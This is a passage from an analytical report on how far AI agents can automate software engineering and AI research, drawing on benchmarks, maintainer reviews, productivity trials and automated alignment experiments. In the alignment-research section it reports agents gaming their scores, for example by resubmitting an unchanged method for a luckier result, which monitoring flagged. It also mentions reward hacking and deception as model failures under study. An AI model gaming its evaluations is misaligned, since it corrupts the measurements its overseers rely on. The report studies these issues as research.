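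- **Replacements for existing software.** Greenblatt found agents especially good at these. He wrote that METR and Epoch AI had results on such tasks still to come, and that he thought better scaffolds and prompts would improve performance further.

Cotra also cites agents' work on a web browser and a port of a large video game. She says such projects would take one person weeks or months, and that the agents' results were imperfect but better than most people expected.

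Published successes can't establish a success rate, since failed projects attract less attention. Greenblatt nevertheless estimated in March 2026 that the 50% horizon was between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He put this at about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, and thought a ratio well over 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a ratio of about four. He thought the 90% horizon on the same tasks was much shorter, and would still be only hours or days at the end of 2026. A company that needs nearly every project to succeed would therefore get much less from these agents than one that can discard failures.

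### How a model that tests its own work recovers from mistakes

Greenblatt attributes these results to the agents' ability to write their own tests and keep fixing whatever fails. Several agents can write tests separately and keep adding more, so one bad test does less damage.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this could lengthen projects so much. Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that will ruin the project unless it is caught. The number of steps the agent can take with a 50% chance of avoiding ruin is about 0.69 divided by the chance of an uncaught mistake:

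- if it catches none of its mistakes: about 69 steps
- if it catches 95%: about 1,390 steps, or 20 times as many
- if it catches 99%: about 6,900 steps, or 100 times as many

The agent is equally error-prone in all three cases. The numbers are invented, but they show that Greenblatt's ratio of 20 doesn't require agents to be 20 times better at writing code.

Each further doubling is also easier because it requires a smaller improvement. Going from 95% to 97.5% doubles the number of steps, and so does going from 97.5% to 98.75%. An agent that recovered from every mistake could work on a project of any length. Greenblatt therefore expects horizons on these tasks to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, and believes this has already begun.

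The calculation assumes that the tests can detect the mistakes that matter, but they can't if the agent has built its own misunderstanding of the task into them.

Cotra gives another reason horizons might lengthen quickly. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split among several people because each step depends on what the last one revealed, but a month-long project usually divides more easily. If most big projects are collections of smaller ones, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to manage projects of any size, with some agents planning and assigning work to the others. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a team benefit from understanding the whole project. She suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months.

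Poor scaffolds at METR may also explain part of Greenblatt's ratio. He thinks better ones would help somewhat on METR's suite, but that most of the gap comes from the tasks. Many of the tasks that models still fail are hard to check or to improve step by step, and some are not typical software engineering. He finds that scaffolding matters most when a task would fill at least a third of the model's context window.

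### Shorter horizons on ordinary company tasks

Greenblatt estimated that the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was a third to a half of the horizon on METR's suite, and he did not think the gap was growing quickly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued in November 2026 that the gap is far larger and widening. He calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The METR-style horizons he derived from Epoch's capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

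Much of the disagreement may come from how the two men measure the gap. An expert can sometimes do a METR task up to ten times faster than the people whose times METR records. If OpenAI's estimates assume that kind of expert, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold, close to Greenblatt's figure. The gap also depends on which success rate is used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, so OpenAI's 50% horizon is probably not far from that range, even though its 80% horizon is only 16 minutes by Naam's calculation.

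Naam says the gap is widening, and neither adjustment explains why it would be. His comparison extrapolates METR's horizons beyond the models METR could measure well. But even on Greenblatt's more favourable figures, agents can do far longer projects when the tests are good than when they are given an ordinary task at work.

### Faulty tests

Automatic checkers can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, contains 500 real problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and hidden tests check whether its solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

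That is at least 82 problems, or about a sixth of the benchmark. An engineer could solve all of them correctly and still fail, perhaps because a test expected a detail that the description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could pass by remembering a solution. A single score does not show whether faulty tests lowered it more than remembered solutions raised it. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

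The same faults would do more harm in training, where a test that rejects correct code teaches the model not to write it. They also limit what can be inferred from the last few tasks that models fail. OpenAI chose to audit problems with high failure rates, so its 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, but it suggests that faulty tests account for a growing share of the remaining failures as models improve.

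### Requirements, maintenance and choosing what to build

Even with better tests, these tasks would still differ in some ways from an engineer's job. METR writes its instructions so that someone with no knowledge of the project can follow them. At work, an engineer may have to find out what a customer meant, or discover that two departments want incompatible things. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. Agents also did substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of using a program. Maintainers' reviews of AI-written code help to explain this gap.

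Code can pass every test and still be difficult to change. Greenblatt told his agents to tidy their code regularly, but they did it too rarely and he had to remind them. He says he has since found ways to make most of the code acceptable, though he still expects some very poor parts. In his experience, poor taste is a major reason for low code quality even when the requirements are precise. On less precise tasks, it is often agents' main limitation.

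When agents copy a program, the designer of the original has already decided what it should do. Greenblatt also spent one or two hours writing initial guidance for his agents on what to pursue, which measurements to use and what infrastructure to rely on. They still tended to stop before attempting serious improvements. He thought 15 minutes of human advice after each day of work could help a great deal, because many of the agents' mistakes were obvious to anyone who kept the larger aim in mind.

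Missing abilities of this kind may explain why models with high benchmark scores do not yet make satisfactory employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

Agents can be useful to an AI company without all these abilities. They can already build well-specified internal tools, for example. But little current AI research consists of tasks that agents can check themselves, so Greenblatt expects that improvement on such tasks alone would speed up research moderately before the remaining work held it back.

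## Software work judged by people

Software teams usually rely on reviewers to judge what tests miss, such as whether code is readable and well documented. Someone responsible for the project (called a "maintainer" in open-source software) either merges a pull request into the main codebase or asks for changes. Researchers have used these decisions, along with how long developers' work takes and the software they release, to find out how much of AI's success on tests carries over to ordinary work.

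### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests, which the model had not seen, 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, which is too few for a reliable rate, but their faults show what the tests missed. All four pull requests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other problems such as verbose or brittle code. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a pull request that had passed, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole task. So the agent's work could still have saved time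 if the faults were quick to find.

METR (2026) later made a larger comparison, in which four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches (sets of code changes) for 95 problems. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They weren't told which patches were human-written, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR scored the models relative to that rate, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

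On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. METR assumed they would also have rejected every patch that failed, although some SWE-bench tests reject correct code. It checked failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where a maintainer would have accepted a failed patch.

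The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the code did not properly fix the problem, it broke something else, or it was poorly written by the project's standards. As Anthropic's models improved, more of their failures were only about quality, and then quality improved too. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. This suggests that quality depends partly on how a company trains its models, and that training on tests does not keep it low.

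METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by tests and about eight minutes when judged by maintainers. These figures are rough because few SWE-bench problems are long enough to estimate a horizon precisely. But if horizons double every four months, a sixfold gap amounts to less than a year of progress, as long as the gap does not widen. Maintainers' acceptance rates did rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best available at their release.

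Each model had a single attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments, which made the comparison harder on AI than ordinary work would be. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. Other conditions favored AI, since the maintainers ignored missing tests and the human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average. Because the changes were so small, the study provides little evidence about large designs.

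### METR's trials with developers

A patch that needs correction may still save time, so researchers have also timed developers with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience on their project and the tasks took two hours. Each developer listed real tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

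Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had shortened their tasks by 20%.

The setting probably mattered a great deal. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Google, which estimated that AI made 96 engineers about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. Those engineers all did the same task, set by the researchers. METR's developers were working on code they knew very well, for projects with strict standards, which left less for AI to contribute.

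The slowdown is weak evidence about current AI. One developer who took part in February 2025 wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the models had already become strikingly more capable since then. The more lasting finding is that experienced developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, a reason for caution about the speed-ups that staff at AI companies report.

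METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Neither result rules out a slowdown.

The trial had also become hard to interpret, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. Suppose this developer had one such task and nine others that each took two hours with or without AI. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer submitted only the other nine, the trial would show no effect.

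METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it harder to time their tasks. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, and reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that newer models cause "material acceleration", but it considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for differences between tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect. It finds a speed-up of about 20%, though this kind of adjustment can't account for the tasks that developers never submitted.

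### A company that doubled its pull requests

Studies of company records avoid the problem of asking people to work without AI, although nobody assigns the AI at random. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized business software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

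By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI had raised output about 1.5-fold by April 2026. The gain was only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and it grew with use. Its size is uncertain, because estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method.

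The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features and bug fixes also rose faster than the total. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The extra code did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change stayed about the same. Developers also did not have to fix AI-written changes unusually often in the following two weeks. These measures would miss code that works now but will be hard to change in a year.

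Merging had also become a weaker test of quality. The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as before with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

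In open-source projects, high merge rates may be weak evidence that the code is good. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that combine human and AI work close without any explicit review.

Adopting AI at the company raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant. Old systems may require knowledge that agents lack, which would fit METR's early finding of a slowdown and Newman's argument about learning on the job. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so He and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from age.

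The company gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and encouraged them to experiment, so the researchers regard the results as closer to an upper bound than an average. The study period includes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so the evidence is much more recent than that from METR's first trial, but it ends before the release of later 2026 models.

### From written code to released software

A pull request is still only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub to see how far the gains reached. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared the two over time. For developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent (those that work alongside the developer and those that work alone),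 they found these increases:

| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of code changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions of software, ready to use) | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits came with only a 30% increase in releases. The release count may understate the gain if each release now contains more, and the data leave out most of companies' internal software.

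Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further work, such as reviewing code or preparing a release. How much a surge of code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. They estimate it at 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for the work that comes after it. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and the other work stays fixed, the model says the next stage's output grows by a factor of

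- (θ × A^(−3) + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ is the initial percentage rise in the next stage's output for each 1% increase in its input. If θ is 0.5, an illustrative value, 2.8 times as much code gives 1.24 times as much output, and unlimited code would give only 1.26 times as much. On these assumptions, better AI coding would add almost nothing until the later work also became faster.

The later work might take so much human effort because reviewers are overloaded with good code, or because the code is poor and each change takes a long time to review. The model allows for both explanations, and the estimate does not distinguish between them.

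The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The supply of new applications had grown in all four since mid-2025, though only slightly in one. But total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any of them, and a growing share of new applications failed to attract even a modest audience. Perhaps AI makes it easier to build things nobody wants, or perhaps people need longer to discover good new software. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations with their data.

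### Missing judgement or too little review

If AI code is not good enough, or AI helps people build the wrong things, then faster coding will do little until models gain better judgement. If the code is good but people cannot review and release it quickly enough, companies could get much more from existing models by reorganising. These explanations predict different results:

| Situation | If AI lacks judgement | If human review is the bottleneck | Evidence so far |
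|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with enough time judge patches without knowing who wrote them | They reject more AI patches | They accept AI and human patches equally often | Maintainers in METR's study rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed tests, after adjustment |
| AI-written code goes through normal review | It needs more rounds of correction | It waits longer but needs no more correction | He and colleagues found that review took about 20% longer, with no more rounds |
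| A company merges code without human review | Faults and reverts increase | They stay about the same | He and colleagues found no rise in the revert rate, but did not measure all faults |
| New software reaches the public | Few people use it | People use it as much as earlier software | Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use, perhaps because discovery is slow |

METR's maintainers provide the best evidence that the AI code itself was deficient. METR paid them by the hour, so they did not have to rush through a growing queue. But the newest model they judged dates from September 2025, while He and colleagues' data run to April 2026. Improvements in AI-written code between those dates could explain part of the apparent disagreement. The maintainers also reviewed code from agents working alone, whereas a company's developers can correct an agent's code before submitting it.

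The data on releases are harder to date. Demirer and colleagues cover tools from 2022 to 2026, so their estimate for coding agents combines early versions with much better recent ones. New code also takes time to reach a release. A small increase in releases could therefore reflect the limits of older agents, or a delay that will disappear as projects finish.

A company could separate the explanations by randomly assigning AI-written changes to human or automated review and letting agents respond to comments in both groups. It would then need to follow the code for a year or more, counting serious failures and recording how long later engineers took to modify it. If the automated group did just as well, much of the human review would have been an avoidable delay. None of these studies assigned review at random, so the changes that skipped human review at the company He and colleagues studied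 may have been safer to begin with.

Even a shortage of reviewers would partly reflect the limits of AI, because reviewing code is expert work too. If automated reviewers were as good as people, companies could use them to clear the backlog of unreviewed code. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such reviewers. Review matters for the Automated Coder milestone because a company that gave up its human engineers would lose the people who review its code as well as those who write it.

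## Tests of AI on research

Research can be harder to check than code. A reviewer can at least run code, but may have to decide whether a research question was worth asking, or whether the experiment could have answered it. AI has made its fastest progress on research that is easier to check, such as work that only aims to improve a number and mathematical proofs that a program can check.

### Research with a number to improve

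Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025. According to Clark, the speedup rose to 16.5 times in November 2025, 30 times in February 2026 and 52 times in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

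Anthropic points out that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so nobody should expect a 52-fold gain in a real training run. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, because they all did the same task.

Clark also collects results from other research tests that a program can score:

| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench: rerun a published study from its code and data | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
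| MLE-Bench: compete in 75 machine learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench: train a small model to do better on a given benchmark | | 25–28% (April 2026) |

The comparable human score on PostTrainBench is 51%. It comes from the finished versions of the same small models, which professional researchers trained, so it doesn't measure what one person could do under the agent's limits.

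In November 2026, OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the company's safety report, lists five tests, including finding out why an experiment failed, writing fast code for an OpenAI chip, and speeding up the training of a small language model. The newsletter describes a huge improvement on the training test. Each test has a correct answer or a measurable score, so none shows whether the model can choose a good research question.

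### Automated alignment researchers

Two Anthropic experiments gave agents more freedom. In the first, which the company published in April 2026, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Their score was the share of a gap they recovered:

- (result − weak supervisor's performance) / (performance after training on correct answers − weak supervisor's performance)

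Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to its full-scale models.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a second, broader experiment, in which agents tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, reward hacking and caving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.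 The agents could see one another's results and reuse one another's code.

The scoring made it hard to succeed by exploiting one benchmark. For each benchmark, the software calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

- (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method achieved half of the possible improvement on each of two benchmarks and none on a third, the geometric mean would be zero, while an ordinary average would be 0.33. The software also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

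The agents found methods that significantly reduced all ten failures. Their top-scoring method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents could work on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. Monitoring detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and Chen and colleagues excluded these cases.

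For comparison, they paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the contest was uneven in three ways:

- The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs after every test.
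- On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. Because a single benchmark without improvement brings the whole score to zero, a promising idea that needed one correction might have scored nothing.
- The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would typically come out about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

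Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the most promising ones. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so even an inefficient search could be good value.

Chen and colleagues also ran a more direct test of research taste. They started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve performance. This suggests that when tests are easy to run and the score is a good measure, a person's sense of where to start adds little. But the agents had read the same earlier research in both cases, so they were still drawing on human ideas.

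The method also works only for failures that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when alignment work is harder to measure, results might look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice.

### Formal proof

In mathematics, a result that is hard to check can be made easy to check. Specialists may take months to check a new proof, and sometimes very few people know the subject well enough to try. Lean, a programming language, lets mathematicians write a theorem and every step of its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from axioms and earlier results.

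Translating a proof into Lean used to take so much work that few mathematicians did it. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates that translating a one-page textbook proof takes days or weeks, even if all the necessary concepts are already in the computer. AI can now write much of the Lean code. Companies can use Lean's checks as a reliable reward in training, and agents can use them to check their own work as they go, so formal proof is among the tasks Greenblatt considers most favourable to AI.

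*Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026) reports that even a basic agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, could reproduce the paper's successes on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On the hardest problems, the basic agent cost more than a more elaborate system. But a correct solution may not be important. Clark describes a project in which mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 Erdős problems. It produced 13 solutions, and the mathematicians thought one might mildly interest others in the field.

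Later in 2026, AI companies announced much bigger results. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Its agents had found a case where a vortex stretches until the solution breaks down. The company says it checked the work in Lean, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI stated the result fully in Lean.

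It is less clear who had the idea, and checking a proof in Lean can't settle that. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before its researchers prompted the model. If he is right, the agents may have completed a proof after people had found the promising approach.

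#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had improved a longstanding result about what fraction of the zeros must lie on the line. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians examined this result, and Claude and another employee produced a version that passed a standard Lean check.

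On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann Hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later.

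A Lean proof can prove the wrong thing even if every step is valid, so experts must also confirm that the code states the problem correctly and that the proof doesn't rely on hidden assumptions (IBTimes Australia, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof. A bug in one checker is unlikely to be present in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

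Alpöge's code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland confirmed that this proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Versions for wider classes of L-functions remain unproved.

IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay casts little doubt on the proof. But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself does not understand every argument.

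This is strong evidence against the idea that AI trained on checkable tasks can only do routine work. It is weaker evidence that AI can do research without human taste. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards particular approaches, though he says it far outpaced him near the end. The August attempt failed, and the later success might have come from a better model, his guidance or both.

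Proofs cannot settle most questions in AI research the way they settle precisely stated theorems. No one can deduce from axioms whether a new training method will still work on a model a hundred times larger, or whether it is the best use of a company's compute.

### New methods for published problems

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, February 2026) is a benchmark that scores results with a program, but the agent has to come up with the idea itself. It uses five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025. It keeps each paper's data, scoring code and older methods for comparison, but removes the new method. The agent then has 12 hours and $10 worth of model use to invent a method that beats the older ones.

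An agent running GPT-5 succeeded in only 1 of 15 runs. In that run, it had to explain a model's predictions about data that change over time, and it scored 0.589, beating the 0.463 scored by the experts' method in the original paper. On average, the agent completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

Many of the agents' failures were mundane. One agent watched a training job for more than ten minutes without noticing that it had stalled. Another started three jobs at once, assumed from their empty logs that they had failed, and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results, because the agents mostly spent the time on retries.

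The agents' ideas were also very similar to one another. One task was to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, every agent used a version of the same method, which added small trainable modules to the model and penalised changes to parts that mattered for earlier tasks. The agents gave their methods different names, and often followed the direction of the older methods in the code.

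To find out whether poor ideas or poor execution limited an agent more, Garikaparthi and colleagues told it the main idea of the missing method. It still usually failed to beat the older methods. In one case, it understood the idea but built a data generator that never produced any data. They concluded that execution was the larger problem. On one task, though, the agent reached 83% of the original paper's score with a hint, compared with 49% in the best of three runs without one.

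### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also removed the automatic score. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

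An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed its papers. On a six-point scale, they gave the personas paper a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

The agents did all the engineering, needing help only with matters such as login details and one bug in the scaffold. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction beforehand expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve.

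The reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The trouble began when the agents had to decide what their results meant:

- **They gave up on ideas too soon.** The agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked sets of data, and dropped them when the tests failed. The one working on tables of data rejected six approaches in 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then claimed that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work, which its reviewer called a huge leap.
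- **They stopped exploring.** The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, because its first test had given some positive results.
- **They answered criticism with caveats.** AI reviewers repeatedly found the same serious faults that the human reviewers later did. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications, and never started again with a better design.
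- **They used their resources badly.** Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own reviewers were still rejecting the papers.
- **They forgot instructions.** Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the best reviewing tool available to it.

The agents did not hide bad results, and they abandoned their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking. The agents therefore failed because of poor judgement, which can make a paper worthless even when the agent reports its results honestly.

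To check whether the scaffold was the problem, the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a suitable real-world dataset, a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose. It too produced no new contribution.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. However, the AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms, so human reviewers' bias probably does not explain the rejections.

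Blind peer review would avoid some of these problems but introduce others. One of three papers by the AI system AI Scientist-v2 passed the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two committees, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. When review is this random, a developer can submit many papers that cost little to produce and report only the one that gets in.

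If the AI reviewers can recognise bad papers, a company might train research agents by rewarding them for satisfying the reviewers. But both papers in this experiment were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A better test would add good unpublished papers to see whether the reviewers can tell the difference. Researchers would then need to train agents to satisfy the reviewers and check whether the reviewers' judgements stay accurate.

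ResearchGym and the Kirgis experiment seem to differ on whether execution or judgement is the main obstacle. Much of the difference probably comes from their models and budgets. GPT-5 had hours and a few dollars in ResearchGym, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 had days and thousands of dollars in the Kirgis experiment. As agents become able to run the experiments, their poor choices affect the outcome more.

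The agents' poor taste was also Greenblatt's main obstacle in automating safety research. He reported for Redwood Research that his agents could do fairly straightforward work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but they sometimes rated work as good when it wasn't. He also asked agents to improve a part of AI development that was already well optimised. They made perhaps a week's progress, mostly through small adjustments, and were poor at finding ideas, choosing between them and deciding how much effort each deserved. These are one researcher's impressions, but the same weakness appeared in the Kirgis experiment, which used different projects.

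### Measuring research taste

Anthropic has tried to measure taste by comparing models' decisions with those of its own researchers. It looked at records from early 2026 of researchers using Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It gave several models the work up to each of these moments and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether each proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

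Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The comparison also favours the models, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human had gone wrong. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when the researcher is about to make a mistake and 20% of the time otherwise. If w is the share of decisions that are mistakes, its overall win rate is

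- 0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

The model would win more than half of the comparisons only if researchers choose badly in more than about 68% of their decisions (w). The test also covers only the next step in an investigation, and choosing what to investigate for the next six months may be a different skill. The judge is a model from the same family as the one being tested.

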